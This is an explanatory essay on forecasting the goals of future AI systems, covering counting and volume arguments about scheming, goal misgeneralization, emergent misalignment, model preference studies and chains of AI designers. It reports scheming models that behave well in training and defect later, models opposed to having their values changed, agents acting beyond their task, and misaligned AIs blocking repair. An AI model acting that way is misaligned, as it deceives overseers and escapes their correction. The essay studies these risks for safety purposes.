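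Suppose a burglar alarm has one sensor on the door and one on the window. The alarm starts with a number b, adds d if the door sensor goes off and w if the window sensor goes off, and rings if the total is above zero. Each of the three numbers can be −1, 0 or 1, so there are 27 settings. There are 16 possible ways for an alarm to respond to the four combinations of sensor readings, and the 27 settings produce only 13 of them.

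| Behaviour | Settings that produce it |
|---|---|
| Never rings | 12 |
| Always rings | 4 |
| Eleven other behaviours, such as ringing only when both sensors go off | 1 each |

Now suppose the training data covers three situations: neither sensor goes off, only the door sensor does, or only the window sensor does. The alarm should stay silent in all three. Two behaviours fit this data: never ringing, and ringing only when both sensors go off. They are equally likely if we count behaviours, but never ringing is 12 times as likely as the other if we count settings.

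A researcher who had long defended counting arguments made the same objection to the essay. He said that he had always meant counts of programs or parameters, and that such counts predict that networks will generalise. This is because a short rule leaves more spare bits than a table of memorised answers, so more programs contain it. Sand-counting was favoured among the 20-bit programs for the same reason.

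Critics replied that real networks have a fixed size and structure, so results about programs of different lengths may not apply to them. That doubt is reasonable, but if it rules out using a count of programs to show that networks generalise, it also rules out using one to show that they scheme.

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, also rejected counts of functions in a memo responding to a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. He said that two of his own published papers had made irrelevant counting arguments. He wrote that repairing the argument about scheming would require estimating how much of parameter space leads to scheming, and that nobody understands networks well enough to do that. He concluded that the existing counts provide practically no evidence that larger networks will turn into schemers under standard training.

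He also criticises Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for assuming that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise its reward. A network need not adopt the reward as its goal, as he had warned in his work on retargetability. But his conclusion is narrower than his tone suggests, because it doesn't cover AIs that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, and he worries about people giving AI agents large projects to carry out.

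### Measuring volume

A real network's parameters can take so many values that researchers measure volumes of parameter space instead of counting settings. According to the volume hypothesis, the main reason SGD produces networks that generalise is that they take up far more volume than other networks with a low loss.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes several earlier results that suggest the same thing. In 2021, Chris Mingard and colleagues found evidence that SGD behaves roughly as if it drew a random network from those that fit the data. A year later, Chiang and colleagues tried methods that don't use gradients. One of them, "Guess & Check", generates random parameters until it finds a network with a low enough loss. On very simple tasks, its networks generalised about as well as those from gradient descent.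 In 2024, Teney and colleagues found that networks with random parameters compute very simple functions.

Guess & Check is infeasible for a large network, so Scherlis and Belrose estimate volumes by starting from a trained network's parameters and moving in a random direction until the network's outputs have changed by more than a small fixed amount. They repeat this in many directions and convert the distances into a volume. Purely random directions give estimates that are far too low because the region, like a needle, extends much further in some directions than in others, and random directions rarely point along its length. They therefore favour directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly.

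One of their subjects was Pythia 31M, a small language model. They estimate that drawing parameters at random, as engineers do before training, has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of producing a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained one. That is about as likely as correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. Training still produced the network, so a network's rarity is almost no evidence about whether training can reach it. Volume is informative only when comparing networks that fit the data about equally well.

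Scherlis and Belrose made such a comparison with two image classifiers of 3.4 million parameters. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images while still fitting the main training data. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of the training. After about 30,000 steps it began to overfit, and its volume fell below that of the normal network, as the hypothesis predicts. The difference showed up even on images that both networks classified equally well. The researchers hope that such measurements could one day help detect scheming.

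They call their results "broadly consistent" with the volume hypothesis but say that no specific version is settled. They don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They think the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training samples networks exactly according to their volume and loss, is probably false.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) tests how much SGD adds by comparing it with random sampling of networks in three architectures and on two datasets. SGD's advantage in generalisation usually shrinks as the training data grows. This suggests that with more data, the bias of SGD itself matters less and volume explains more of the outcome. If the trend holds for the largest AIs, volume would be a good guide to what their training produces.

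Someone would still have to work out the volumes of honest and scheming networks, and the number of possible goals matters again here. Nobody knows any of these numbers for a large AI. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that the volume hypothesis can hold even if each region of good networks is small, as long as there are many such regions. Many small regions of bad networks can also add up to a large volume. Suppose that honest networks occupy one region with a volume of 100, and that each of 1,000 hidden goals has its own region with a volume of 1. A schemer with any particular goal is then 100 times less likely than an honest network, but schemers as a whole are ten times more likely. With only 10 hidden goals, honest networks would be ten times more likely than schemers.

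### What simplicity implies about goals

A preference for simple functions explains much of why networks generalise, but the simplest function that fits the data may not be the one people want. If the alarm's owner wants it to ring when both sensors go off, the 12-to-1 odds are against him. He can fix this by adding the fourth situation to the training data. An AI's developers can do the same only for situations they think of and can reproduce.

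Some people use simplicity to argue that we should expect scheming. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so SGD could give it whichever one is simplest, whereas an honest AI must have the goal its developers intended. A later reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay argued that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing here. The list of goals that begins with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness", and a program that takes its goal from whatever random bits are in its memory is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness". The reviewer granted that effective deception also requires planning ability, which small networks lack, but thought we could assume a very powerful AI would have it.

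Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters a schemer would save. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes a million parameters, or a millionth of the network. The saving is probably smaller still, because a schemer has to understand what its developers want and so needs the concept of honesty anyway. It saves only on the instruction that makes one concept its goal, and a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of 2^50 concepts.

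A schemer also has to do the extra work of recognising that good behaviour serves its goal and repeatedly checking whether it can safely stop behaving well. If recognising this takes 10 of the 10,000 steps of computation available for each answer, it uses 0.1% of the thinking time. That is 1,000 times the share of parameters that a simpler goal would save.

Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, and it assumes that a given share of the parameters matters about as much as the same share of the steps. It still makes the argument from simple goals look weak. But as AIs get larger, the extra parameters and extra steps both become a smaller part of the total (ten extra steps would make little difference to an AI with plenty of time to think), and other influences could easily outweigh them.

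Belrose and Pope also parody the argument from simplicity by applying it to overfitting. A network that gave the same answer to every new input would follow a very simple rule outside its training data, so by the same reasoning SGD should tend to produce it. This parody is weaker than the first because the network also has to fit the training data, and a list of 992 correct sums followed by "otherwise answer zero" is longer than the rule for addition. A schemer doesn't need a list of exceptions, because its single rule of doing whatever serves its goal leads to good behaviour in training and bad behaviour later.

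### Yudkowsky and Soares on inner drives

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that knowing what an AI was trained to do gives developers no simple way to predict what it will end up wanting. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who had surviving children. Nobody could easily have predicted from this that people would love ice cream. In an online appendix, they apply the idea to friendly chatbots. Many possible goals could make an AI enjoy playing a nice character, and they think most of those goals would lead to disaster if a powerful AI pursued them hard.

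Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that we could say the same about anyone. A colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be generous, or might be planning to poison everybody. Many possible goals could lead someone to share food, and perhaps most of them aren't generous, but we don't suspect a plot without specific evidence of one. The three, who co-founded the company Mechanize, also complain that the theory is hard to test, because Yudkowsky and Soares treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence of strange drives but dismiss its good behaviour as weak evidence because developers trained the AI to show it.

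The biscuit example is a good reply to an argument that only counts goals. However, we trust the colleague because we belong to the same species and have known thousands of people who shared food without poisoning anyone. He is also free not to bake. If his employer had corrected him a million times until he brought biscuits, we would learn much less about his character from them. We have a long record for people, a short one for AIs, and none for AIs that could overpower us. The complaint about testing is fair, since a theory that fits both good and bad behaviour gains little support from either. One commenter answered that an argument can be sound before the danger it describes is visible.

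Barnett and colleagues also reject the analogy with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network. They think training is more like human upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This is a good reason to expect a closer link between training and goals than between evolution and goals. But gradient descent adjusts parameters to reduce the loss, so if an honest network and a scheming one have the same loss, nothing in the loss would move training from one to the other.

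In a later essay, segyges compares the whole argument to one that creationists use against evolution. They calculate the chance of a working protein forming at random, get a figure such as 1 in 10^77, and conclude that evolution can't have produced it. The calculation leaves out selection, which keeps what works in each generation, and the similarity between working proteins. The proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% alike, so getting from one to the other is easy, although producing either from nothing would be very hard. AI developers likewise start from human data and earlier AIs, and study what they have before taking the next step.

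Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that an advanced AI's preferences will match ours, however people train it. According to segyges, this phrase makes sense only as a comparison between the sizes of two spaces, because human researchers always have some chance of solving a problem. That is probably too strong, since someone could reach the same conclusion from the claim that training regularly produces drives its designers didn't intend, which the ice cream example is meant to illustrate.

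The comparison with proteins also supports the pessimists in one respect. Selection is very effective at finding rare things that help organisms reproduce, but it doesn't find whatever an onlooker would like. SGD is just as effective at finding networks with a low loss. Learning how selection works removes a creationist's reasons to doubt that proteins could evolve, but learning how SGD works leaves open whether a low loss guarantees the goals that people want.

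According to segyges, we don't need to survey every possible mind to know roughly what the next training run will produce, just as a civil engineer can judge a bridge without listing every arrangement of steel and concrete. But the engineer can also test the bridge with lorries heavier than anything it will have to carry, while developers can't safely test a powerful AI by giving it a real chance to seize control.

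## What the systems already built show

No developer can safely run that test on a powerful AI, but researchers have run many other tests on existing AIs. Each of these AIs belongs to a trained-in class, so a single one can show that the class includes an AI with a given property. Researchers can also learn something about how varied the class is by comparing many networks.

### Similar maps of the world

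A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before it produces an output. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks with different training data and different tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. If there were a great many unrelated ways to do well at a task, we might instead expect the representations of successful networks to have little in common.

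They couldn't compare the numbers directly, because two networks may use lists of different lengths, so they compared neighbours. For a photograph of a beagle, say, they would find the ten other photographs that a vision network represents most similarly. They would then find the ten captions, from the same set of photographs, that a language network represents most like the beagle's caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all the photographs. They also used this method to compare 78 vision networks with one another, and those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Better language networks also had more in common with vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

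Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the evidence for the hypothesis was an effect of network size. Some similarity measures give wide networks, which use longer lists of numbers, high scores even when the networks are unrelated. Deep networks also score higher because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 32 layers each, that means 1,024 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

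To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the photographs, recalculated the scores each time, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffling produced. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language networks. One popular measure, which compares the whole pattern of similarities, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language network's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. By their formula, two unrelated layers would share about 1% of their neighbours in a test with 1,024 photographs, so 16% is far above chance, although most neighbours still differ.

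Capable networks are therefore converging on which things are more alike, such as a beagle being more like a spaniel than like a lorry, but not on how much more alike they are. Later work indicates that even this conclusion depends on the choice of test. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds that the score depends on the photographs and captions used in a test as well as on the networks. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two networks share with a list of all the criteria on which they match, instead of one number.

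These results favour a fairly narrow reference class as far as knowledge is concerned. Huh and colleagues suggest that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer are suitable for a network that does many tasks well. They expect less convergence among specialised systems. But networks that represent the same things as similar could still have different goals.

### What models prefer when asked

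Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models about their preferences by having each choose between pairs of outcomes. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for scores for the outcomes that would predict each model's choices, allowing for some randomness.

If preferences were random, they would be circular in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, as in Manheim's table. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Larger models also had more similar preferences to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues think is probably because their training data overlaps. Developers would not have chosen some of the values that emerged. GPT-4o, for example, made choices that implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more opposed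 to gaining power by force, but also more opposed to having their values changed.

These scores may depend on the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put similar choices to five models while the models worked on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with those from a bare question. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. Saving lives ranked above receiving money, which ranked above going into debt. But on average 61% of the 50 outcomes changed rank between at least two settings, and for the typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed by a factor of about 2.5 between settings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a single death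 for six of seven world regions. It did so for none of the regions when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or answering a bare question.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests a different kind of consistency. Someone who prefers a week's holiday to a free dinner should also prefer a better holiday to the same dinner. The study had models compare seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, with 30 fixed alternatives. On average, a model's preference for the outcome rose or held steady with every improvement in only 59.5% of cases. The best result was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Larger models weren't reliably better; GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% with reasoning, below the smaller GPT-5.4 mini at 74.3%.

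This test is strict, since a model fails it by choosing an ordinary holiday 20 times out of 20 and a better one 19 times. Most results still followed a clear trend, so the models were responding to the improvements, if unevenly. They were least consistent about personal freedom and religion and most consistent about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data, which would be another sign of the data's influence.

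Even a consistent preference may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them what a sponsor would fund if their work won. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the prize. The table leaves out ties.

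| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often judges preferred work from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model had ranked highly | Prize it had ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Prize goes to a harmful cause | No prize | 40.5% |

The models could write better or worse, but the prizes they preferred made no detectable difference. Perhaps they didn't believe in the sponsor. The harmful prizes did affect their work, although developers had probably trained them to avoid helping such causes. The study also covers only writing quality. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

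A uniform draw from all possible goals would almost never produce so many models that rank lives above money and money above debt. Human text and the developers' later training have evidently narrowed the range of values that models express. But these models don't behave much like agents with one fixed final goal. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that models gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the subjective questions when asked each one five times, even with settings that kept randomness low. Arguments about what an agent would do to protect its final goal may therefore apply poorly to such models, though developers could train later ones to be more consistent.

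### Goals that nobody intended

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. The researchers had rewarded the right thing, since the coin was the only source of reward. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles in the new levels, so it had kept its skills and used them to pursue a different goal.

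To find out what the agent was pursuing, the researchers let it pass through the wall that had always stood beside the coin. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. Yet the part of the system that predicts future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So one training run had produced two different wrong targets in the same system, "move right" and "reach the wall".

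Small changes to the training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers placed the coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find them everywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another algorithm learned the right goal from the original levels and further practice in the new levels, without any information about rewards in the new ones.

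These results count against the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. "Get the coin" and "move right" fitted equally well, but repeated training runs kept producing agents that moved right. In a maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues expect unintended goals to be ones that correlate with the reward in training and are easier to learn. The class of likely goals may therefore be narrow but not centred on the goal the designers wanted. However, their agents were small networks playing simple games, and the researchers deliberately looked for settings that would separate the intended goal from an unintended one.

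Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower set of examples, can change a language model's behaviour far beyond those examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also began to behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect with other kinds of bad example and in models that learn from rewards. It links the effect to patterns inside the network that correspond to characters, especially one labelled a "toxic persona".

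On this account, a model that has read a great deal of human writing can imitate many sorts of people. Training it to write bad code makes it more like someone who would do that on purpose, and such a person would behave badly in other ways too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this idea on four models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Strengthening individual patterns inside well-behaved models made them give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting the patterns in misaligned models brought those models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the patterns and found many stories about villains and domination.

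The characters seem to be there before the bad training begins. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how to find the relevant structure in a model before it is fine-tuned to misbehave. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. They also tried various training schedules, but found no convincing case in which a model learned the narrow lesson equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

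This is good evidence that human data shapes what training produces, including what goes wrong. The misaligned models resembled villains from human stories more than machines that count sand. A capable villain could still do enormous harm, and a little training can make a model act like one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on a small number of harmless examples can reverse the change, even when the examples are unrelated to the original problem. We can't use the 62% to estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers were trying to produce bad behaviour.

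### Consistent errors and random ones

If an AI pursued one wrong goal, we would expect its failures to point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether they do. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. An archer whose arrows all land in the same spot to the left of the target has high bias and no variance. If her arrows scatter evenly around the target, she has high variance and little bias.

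Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Models became less coherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared attempts at the same task. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than small ones on easy questions but, if anything, less coherent on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

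The measurements don't support so strong a conclusion. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. Suppose the archer starts with a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, which makes her 10% incoherent. After practice, these fall to 0.25 and 0.75. She is now 75% incoherent, although her total error is a tenth of what it was and her arrows land closer together. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the study switches between this technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the results also fit an explanation that has nothing to do with the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts that the finding is important, but argues that it combines failures with different causes and remedies.

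The choice of tasks matters too. Most had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could dominate as models improve. A scheming model could also go undetected in these tests, as in other tests of behaviour.

One of their reasons for expecting incoherence is a claim about a very wide class. In the space of all dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time according to a rule), they say, those that optimise a fixed goal have "measure zero", or roughly a zero share. They infer that AIs won't act as optimisers unless someone makes a considerable effort. But developers do make that effort when they train AIs to finish long tasks, and networks that can add are also a vanishing share of possible networks. Their other reason is better because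 it concerns how the systems work. Small random errors build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. When the researchers averaged several answers from one model, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. An AI can't average actions that it can take only once, but it can often check its work before acting.

### A small family of systems

Some developers now write down the character they want their models to have. In January 2026 Anthropic published "Claude's new constitution", which it uses in training. The document explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and it generally puts support for human oversight ahead of Claude's other aims because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Anthropic therefore recognises that training may not produce the character it intends. Finding out whether a model has the character its developers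 described requires testing the model, and the work of Trhlik and colleagues suggests doing so in more than one setting.

A constitution can still influence which minds a company builds, and another company might write a very different one. This is part of a sampling problem that affects nearly all of this evidence. Today's language models mostly have similar designs, learn from overlapping text, and come from a few companies that hire from the same pool of researchers. Agreement among 23 of them is therefore strong evidence about models like these, but much weaker evidence about the wider range of minds that could be built.

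Statisticians have a formula for this. If every pair in a sample of n has a correlation of ρ, the average of the sample is only as informative as the average of this many independent cases:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 23 models and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is 23 ÷ 12, or about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is only about seven. Nobody knows the actual correlation among AI models, and it will differ from one property to another. But the number of models in a study is a poor guide to how much of the class the study covers. Ajayi and colleagues, for example, tested 16 configurations, six of which were versions of GPT-5.4.

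Huh and colleagues recognise that their evidence has this weakness. Researchers often try to imitate human thinking, and they favour designs that run well on the available computer chips. Networks might therefore converge because of their builders' habits, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. If so, the convergence would be real, but we could infer little from it about minds that other people, or later AIs, could build.

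The sampling problem matters less for existence claims. The CoinRun agent shows that training with a correct reward can produce a wrong goal, however unusual that agent may be. The sampling problem is also less serious for a forecast about a company's next model if the company uses much the same data and methods as before, but it gets worse as methods change. If later AIs learn less from human text and more from rewards for completing long tasks, we would have less reason to expect the values that today's models share, or their villains. The CoinRun agent learned entirely from rewards, so in that one respect it may resemble those later AIs more than today's chatbots do.

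## Choosing a class for forecasts and for safety decisions

How much we can learn about later AIs from today's depends on how much the methods change. In 2016 the best-known AI was AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go. Suppose someone had asked then whether the most popular AIs of 2026 would be fluent in English. Hardly any logically possible minds know English, so a forecaster who treated those AIs as a random draw from all such minds would have thought this almost impossible. A forecaster who used game-playing programs as the reference class would have reached the same wrong answer, because AlphaGo knew no English either.

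Forecasters who used the wide class left out what people knew about the builders, who had vast amounts of text and wanted products that customers could talk to. Using the narrow class meant assuming that later AIs would resemble existing ones.

### Starting from causes

A good class for a forecast groups minds by whatever produces the property in question. Bostrom gives the example of an intelligent alien. It wouldn't be very surprising if the alien cared about food, injury, predators or its offspring, because evolution tends to produce creatures with such concerns. An AI need not care about any of them. We can guess at the alien's motives without ever having met one, because we know what kind of process would have made it.

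The best class also depends on how far ahead we are forecasting. If a company will train its next model much as it trained the last few, those models are a good class. A forecast about 2040 has to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet. It also helps to try several classes before arguing about which to use, since there is no need to choose if they all give roughly the same answer.

Some people doubt that any class is suitable. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner put the chance of catastrophe at 2–20% and asked for better reasons to raise it. One commenter replied that debates about the proper reference class are endless because no species has ever created something smarter than itself. The commenter compared the dispute to arguing, before anyone had invented the engine, about whether people could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour.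 People often do survive it, but that depends on the boat and the pilot.

The commenter therefore wanted to discuss particular kinds of AI, including who would control them and what safeguards they would have. This is good advice, and it amounts to using narrower reference classes. The commenter also started from a probability of about one half, for lack of evidence either way. That figure is harder to defend because it relies on the principle of indifference.

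### A class that grows

The definition of a class of constructible minds should include a date as well as a builder and a budget. A list of the minds people could build in 2016 would have left out today's chatbots, which depend on the Transformer, a network design that researchers published in 2017. Engineers rarely lose old methods, so the class of minds they could build mostly grows. The class of minds likely to be built can change completely, because builders stop using methods that are no longer worthwhile.

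Growth in the class of buildable minds affects some claims more than others. If people can build a mind that deceives its makers, they will still be able to after they invent new methods, but a claim that no buildable mind can do so could become false. Claims about "most" buildable minds can become either true or false. In the catalogue of a million designs, engineers could build 1,000, of which 300 were benign. If a new method let them build 4,000 more, of which 200 were benign, the benign share would fall from 30% to 10%. If 3,600 of the new designs were benign, it would rise to 78%.

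AIs that design other AIs could enlarge the class much further, because they might find designs that no human team would ever find. Armstrong allows for this when he defends the orthogonality thesis for any superintelligence that people could "directly or indirectly build". He mentions directed evolution, self-improvement and committees of AIs as ways to build one, and he points out that the designing AIs could themselves have almost any goal.

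Goertzel gives a reason to expect less variety when he writes that a mind taught by humans is not random and that "its descendants are not random either". This is compatible with Armstrong's position, because Armstrong asks which minds a chain of designers could produce and Goertzel asks which ones it probably would. But a process that is far from random can still produce descendants very different from their ancestors. Breeders produced chihuahuas from the descendants of wolves, which nobody who knew only wolves would have predicted.

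Goertzel doesn't expect the descendants to keep their ancestors' goals. He tends to agree that a human-level AI with human-friendly goals would probably lose them eventually if it could modify itself freely. If powerful AIs competed, he says, the winners might be those willing to create successors very unlike themselves, because they would have more designs to choose from. He doubts that such a simple competition is likely, though. Armstrong, by contrast, expects AI designers to resist changes to goals. If he is right, the first AI in the chain matters a great deal, because its successors would preserve its mistakes.

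A simple model shows what each possibility would mean. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing on good goals, and goals that have gone wrong stay wrong. The chance that the goals are still good is 0.95^10, or about 60%, after ten generations, and about 8% after fifty. Now suppose that whenever the goals have gone wrong, the next generation has a 20% chance of getting them right again. The chance of good goals then settles at 80%, however long the chain becomes:

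long-run chance of good goals = repair rate ÷ (repair rate + failure rate) = 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05)

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has said that a well-aligned model might discover new ways to keep its successors safe, but has warned that misalignment could also compound from one generation to the next. We can't take the repair rate for granted, because an AI whose goals had gone wrong might try to prevent the repair. People, or separate AIs that didn't share the fault, would have to make it.

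### AIs that already do AI research

AI companies have begun to hand parts of this work to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The report also describes an experiment in which AI agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

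However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation uses 3.1 working days of agent effort for every human working day, but that people still set its priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the share that agents completed without help rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

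People still decide what kind of AI to build next, while AIs do more and more of the building. Anthropic thinks progress could stall if good research judgement turns out to need a new design, although it considers a stall unlikely. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the systems of the next few years to "increasingly drive their own development". Forecasters can reasonably assume that people will direct the design of the next model, but not that they will still do so several generations ahead.

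### Three grounds for prediction

Bostrom describes how to predict what a superintelligence would do from its designers' intentions, from what it inherits from a human being, or from the means that would be useful for a wide range of goals. None of these three methods involves drawing a mind from a set.

Designers' intentions are a good guide when designers can give an AI a goal that it will keep pursuing. Developers can only partly do this today. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed", and that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a trained system will generalise to new situations. His example is a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but they took other actions that went beyond their task and against the spirit of their training. Designers' intentions are therefore most informative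 about situations similar to those the training covered.

Inheritance applies most clearly to brain emulations. An accurate enough copy of a devoted nurse's brain might still care about patients, and might continue to do so after engineers made it much more intelligent. Bostrom warns that copying errors or later changes could corrupt its values.

Language models also inherit something from human writing, though much more loosely. Pachocki describes an alignment method that tries to draw on the part of that writing that reflects good behavior. The method can fail because enough training on very hard objectives can teach a model to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them. Inheritance is therefore a better guide to a model that developers have changed only a little.

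The argument from useful means requires the least knowledge of an AI's goals. Bostrom thinks it becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because they are more likely to notice what would help them. It applies to agents that plan ahead, and the work of Gallow, Thorstad and Tarsney limits what we can infer even about those. Bostrom also recognises that an agent would usually want to keep its final goals but might change them to win the trust of a trading partner, or discard part of a complicated goal if storing that part would use more resources than it was likely to be worth.

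For a closely supervised assistant, the designers' intentions and the training data are by far the best evidence. If an AI came from a long chain of AI designers, we might know little about the last designer's intentions, and the AI might retain little of what the first AI in the chain learned from people. We would then have to rely mostly on the argument from useful means, which leaves an AI's final goal unknown.

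### Combining several classes

A forecaster who can't decide between classes can give each a weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that she wants the chance that a certain future AI will do serious harm. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it will come from present methods, a 25% chance that it will come from new methods devised by people, and a 5% chance that it will come from a chain of AI designers whose work nobody understands. She expects 5% of the systems made by present methods to be harmful, 30% of those made by new human methods, and 99% of those made by the chain. Her forecast is:

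0.70 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.035 + 0.075 + 0.0495 = 0.1595

The total is about 16%. The chain of AI designers contributes 31% of that total with only 5% of the weight, while present methods contribute 22% with 70% of the weight.

When a forecaster gives weights to different groups of AIs, each weight is the probability that a particular process will make the AI she is forecasting. The groups must not overlap. If she gave one weight to "systems made by present methods" and another to "all possible minds", she would count some AIs twice, because the first group is part of the second.

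The answer depends heavily on the smallest weight, as the table shows.

| Present methods | New human methods | Chain of AI designers | Chance of harm | Share of that chance from the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 74% | 25% | 1% | 12% | 8% |
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 16% | 31% |
| 55% | 25% | 20% | 30% | 66% |
| One third | One third | One third | 45% | 74% |

Each percentage point of weight that she moves from present methods to the chain adds 0.94 points to the total. If new research convinced her that only 2.5% of systems made by present methods are harmful, instead of 5%, the total would fall by just 1.75 points. She would learn more by finding out whether the chain deserves a weight of 1% or 20%. Until she can do that, reporting a range of 12% to 30% would be more honest than reporting only 16%.

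A developer can change these weights, which an outsider can only estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. For example, a rule against letting AIs design their successors without human review might reduce the chain's weight from 5% to 1%. If the weight on present methods rose by the same amount, the forecast would fall from 16% to 12%.

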